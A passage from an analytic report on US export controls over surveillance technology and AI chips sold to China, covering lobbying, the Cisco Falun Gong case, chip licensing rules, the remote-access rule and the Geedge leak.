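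The case of IBM's i2 software supports arguments both for and against tighter controls. Landasoft produced a substitute, but only after selling i2 for years. By 2015, a ban on i2 would probably have changed little in Xinjiang, but a ban in 2011 might have left Landasoft without a model for its own product.

Nvidia's argument is also about commercial customers, most of whom could still buy under a rule limited to police buyers. Chinese rivals would gain the police orders but not those from banks and universities. Some of the people calling for change do not base their case on slowing China down. Haitiwaji objects that the United States sells the technology "despite knowing the potential for serious consequences", which would apply even if a Chinese company could make the next sale.

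Suppliers in other countries could also sell what US controls block. Cota and colleagues accept that unilateral US controls have limited effect, and they recommend adding surveillance technology as a new category in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen countries coordinate export controls. They also report that during their field research in Turkey, officials often said the threat of Chinese economic retaliation limited what they could do.

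### Did lobbying defeat the bills?

Smith and Wyden blamed money. Burke and colleagues looked for evidence in lobbying disclosures and found that technology and telecom companies and their trade associations had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists who listed important China-related trade bills "among other issues".

If a lobbyist worked on taxes, patents and a China bill in the same quarter, the total includes the spending on all three. It is therefore the most that could have been spent on lobbying for China bills, and the amount for bills on police technology must be smaller. The disclosures don't show how much smaller.

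Heavy spending on lobbying also doesn't show that the lobbying worked. Most bills in Congress fail, whether or not anyone opposes them. Some of the attempts to control surveillance exports had other problems, such as the lack of time in 2008 and the complexity of Wolf's draft. Smith and Wyden saw the lobbying from inside Congress, so their view deserves attention, but sponsors of failed bills have a reason to blame the other side's money. The failure of the four cloud proposals more strongly suggests that lobbying worked, given how many lobbyists were involved, but lobbyists work on any bill that threatens their clients, including bills that would have failed anyway.

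Cota and colleagues doubt that a lack of political will is the main problem. They note that a 2021 law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour passed the House by 428 votes to 1 and the Senate unanimously, and that Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, which Nvidia said would cost it $5.5 billion. The comparisons are imperfect because the import law most directly affected producers in Xinjiang, while controls on police technology would take sales from some of America's largest companies. Trump's August 2025 deal with Nvidia also eased the chip restrictions. Industry opposition very likely contributed to the failures, but the AP's figures cannot show how much.

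### The Cisco lawsuit

People harmed by surveillance cannot use export law to claim compensation, because only the government enforces it. In 2011, practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, instead sued Cisco in a US court. They alleged that the company had tailored technology for the Golden Shield, knowing that the authorities would use it to track, detain and torture believers. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) cites, in support of similar claims, a 2008 Cisco presentation advertising that the company's products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. One plaintiff said that the officials who tortured him brought up his emails and a Falun Gong website he had created anonymously, according to *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026).

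The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over civil claims by foreigners for violations of international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue a person who "subjects" them to torture. Neither law mentions aiding and abetting, so the plaintiffs had to persuade the courts that someone who helped the torturers could be liable too.

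In its defence, Cisco told the Associated Press that the suit threatened companies "merely for legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services", and it suggested in court that Congress had authorised the sales through its post-Tiananmen legislation. Smith and Moolenaar called that suggestion false and wrote that nothing in the law's history showed that Congress wanted technology exports to Chinese police to go unregulated.

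The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case proceed in 2023. According to the Human Rights Law Foundation's *Current Cases*, the judges reasoned that the absence of a general ban on networking exports "does not absolve" a company that designs and sells particular tools when the sale assists grave abuses. But TechNet, a network of technology executives, the Chamber of Commerce, and others argued that companies should not be liable for what foreign governments do with lawfully bought products.

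The Trump administration did the opposite of what Smith and Moolenaar had asked. In February 2026 it urged the Supreme Court to rule for Cisco, the legal reporter Y. Peter Kang wrote in *Cisco Shouldn't Face Falun Gong Torture Suit, Feds Tell Justices* (2026).

On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six of the U.S. Supreme Court's nine justices that courts may not create new grounds for suing over violations of international law. She reasoned that this power belongs to Congress and that such suits inherently risk harming foreign policy. The Court also held that the 1991 act covers those who subject a person to torture but not those who assist them. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority had shut out "virtually every future litigant" seeking redress under the older statute.

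The justices did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged or whether export rules had allowed it, and no trial tested the evidence. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argues that the ruling clears the way for American companies to help repressive governments, though victims may still be able to sue in state and foreign courts. Congress could also give them a right to sue in federal court.

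Without such a law, the main federal restraints on these sales are export controls and sanctions. Cota and colleagues give the maximum penalty for breaking the export rules as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. But BIS can impose it only if a company broke a rule, so it can't penalise a company for a sale to a Chinese police bureau that needed no licence, whatever the police did with the product.

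## Have US controls tightened, and do they slow Chinese surveillance?

Between August 2025 and December 2026, the US loosened its controls on advanced AI chips and then tightened them again, but it added no general rule on sales to Chinese police. The chip controls still matter for surveillance because the newest systems for predicting who will cause trouble need a lot of computing power. Some evidence suggests that a chip shortage has slowed work on such systems, but it comes mainly from one company.

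### The H20 deal

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, making it slow enough to stay within the limits BIS set in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales, and in July the administration promised to grant licences. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China.

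Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In late July, twenty former officials and security specialists wrote to him asking him to restore the ban. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The signatories argued that the H20 was well suited to running finished AI models and would serve weapons and intelligence surveillance as well as consumer products. Their main concern was China's military, but the point about finished models also applies to policing, since a police force is more likely to run a model than to train one. The 15% payment gave Washington money from each sale but didn't address this concern, because it didn't restrict who used the chips.

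### The Affiliates Rule

At the end of September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. This Affiliates Rule covered ordinary servers and software as well as AI chips, so of the measures in this period it came closest to covering the trade the AP had described. BIS published it three weeks after the AP's first articles, but no known source connects the two, and the rule applied to subsidiaries regardless of why the parent was listed.

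The rule was in force for about six weeks. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce at the end of October, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November. A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in its summary of the decision. China's commerce ministry announced on the same day that it was extending the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations, also for two months, and attributed this to the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

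The matching dates suggest the Affiliates Rule has become something to bargain with. Meanwhile, a Hikvision subsidiary that isn't itself on the list can still buy many American products without a licence.

### Sales of the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS used to refuse licences for such chips by default, but now judges each application separately.

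The conditions in the Federal Register partly concern American supply, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume its maker ships to US customers. Buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the sale must comply with existing controls on restricted users.

Those conditions should exclude a police bureau that applies under its own name. They are much less useful against a commercial company that works for the police, or one that takes over other work and so frees chips for the police. Benson and Goldstein (2026) make this objection in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, arguing that nobody can reliably separate commercial from state computing in China.

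Chinese companies immediately placed large orders, but Beijing blocked them. According to Benson and Goldstein, it wanted to speed up domestic chipmaking and gain leverage over access to better chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the previous quarter.

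On 31 May 2026, BIS also confirmed that its November 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The Trump administration's retreat from a later Biden rule had left the requirement's status unclear, according to the trade-law bulletin *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*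 that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

Commerce was under pressure at the time over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News.

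*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. But officials had been working on it for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that it could help the department answer its critics. So the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. No known source credits the AP's reporting on Chinese police for the rule.

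The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips in a data centre rather than the act of logging in. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a significant volume of computing power. This applies wherever the data centre is and whether or not the customer gets access through an intermediary. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and the rule treats Macau and other places under US arms embargoes in the same way.

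If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the computing-power threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work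 across several sites.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt from this licence requirement if the seller files reports, but the control on serving Chinese customers still applies to them. BIS used the same document to repeal the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system it had never enforced.

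BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced AI on American chips. It gives weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation as examples of the danger. It doesn't list policing, although it did name surveillance when it introduced the chip controls in 2022.

### Would it reach the AP's examples?

Most of the cloud use that the AP found would probably fall outside the rule. The rule covers Chinese customers such as SDIC Contech, the state-owned company that sought data analysis services on AWS and Azure. But ordinary data analysis runs mostly on general-purpose processors, which the rule does not cover, and few companies would need close to 760 H200s for it. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute wanted OpenAI's services, which do run on advanced chips. But if renting one chip costs $2.50 an hour, the institute's $280,000 would rent only about a dozen for a year.

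Small customers like these could still be affected if they shared a data centre with much larger Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to access at a whole data centre or linked group of data centres, and advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that a cloud company buys and uses inside the United States.

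Hikvision and Dahua, which used AWS to offer networked surveillance to customers abroad, are also Chinese companies. Storing and streaming video takes few advanced chips, so this service could probably continue without a licence. The rule would matter if either company rented a large cluster in, say, Malaysia to train a new model for recognising people or predicting their behaviour.

### The annual defence bill

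Congress may soon restrict chip exports further through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it passes every year. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

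Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the final bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it includes a provision on renting chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines and would give allied countries 150 days to align their controls with US ones.

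These measures have better prospects than the similar GAIN AI Act had in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and Congress left it out of the defence bill. But as Faisal describes them, none of the three would require a licence to sell a database or a link-analysis program to a Chinese police bureau. A separate bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, has passed the House and would extend export controls to remote access. It could do more about cases like SDIC Contech's if BIS used the new power for ordinary cloud services as well as for advanced chips.

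### The Geedge documents

In September 2025 a large collection of internal data from Geedge Networks appeared online. Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring and monitoring the internet, and has exported its products to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Benson and Goldstein of Vanderbilt University studied minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. They had earlier examined documents from GoLaxy, another Chinese company, which uses AI personas to manipulate people on social media, but their evidence about chips comes from Geedge.

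Geedge's researchers were exploring how to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to analyze huge volumes of intercepted data. They discussed linking people's physical movements to their online activity in real time, and combining this with their browsing and social ties. They aimed to profile people the company called "harmful" and predict what they would do next, and with whom. Benson and Goldstein caution that the system's current abilities are unclear and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hoped.

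In the leak's latest documents, from 2024, the researchers mentioned "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the processors that run AI models. They had some A800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 controls and that Washington restricted in October 2023. The team looked for ways to get more out of these chips and went back to relying on knowledge graphs, which store people, places and events and the connections between them. Knowledge graphs need much less computing power than large language models.

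It is hard to tell how much of this was due to US controls. Benson and Goldstein point out that Chinese demand for chips surged as Washington cut the supply, with Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all training large models. A smaller company might have struggled to get enough chips even without the controls. But the controls very likely made the shortage worse by reducing the supply.

Benson and Goldstein have no similar company with plenty of chips to compare with Geedge, and engineers sometimes drop a method because it works badly rather than because they lack chips. They write that Geedge's progress "appears to have slowed", which is a fair reading of the documents. Their claim that export controls were "quietly suffocating Beijing's surveillance ambitions" goes well beyond what one company's papers can support, and they were arguing for stricter controls. They accept that China will find ways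 around a shortage, and defend the controls as a way to gain time to build defences.

Police can also do great harm with older methods. Landasoft's program for Xinjiang connected records about people much as a knowledge graph does, years before large language models were in wide use. A chip shortage might delay Geedge's system without affecting one like Xinjiang's.

### Replacement and smuggling

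The AP found that American sales to Chinese police slowed from 2019. The slowdown can't be attributed to export controls alone, because public outrage over Xinjiang came at the same time as the sanctions. The police did not necessarily do less surveillance either, since Chinese companies replaced some of the products. Controls on foreign database and server software might have had the most effect, because it was the hardest to replace, but BIS restricted most of it only for buyers on the Entity List.

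Advanced chips have been under much tighter control, but many have reached China anyway. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be at least several hundred thousand chips. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reported.

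The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected its sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry, which was still open in November 2026, and nobody has proved that Megaspeed broke export law.

None of this evidence shows police using the smuggled chips. If Benson and Goldstein are right that chips in one part of China's economy free up capacity elsewhere, smuggling could help surveillance companies even when the chips go to ordinary businesses, but nobody has measured that effect. The remote-access rule has already had some commercial effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. It is much too early to see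 any effect on Chinese surveillance.
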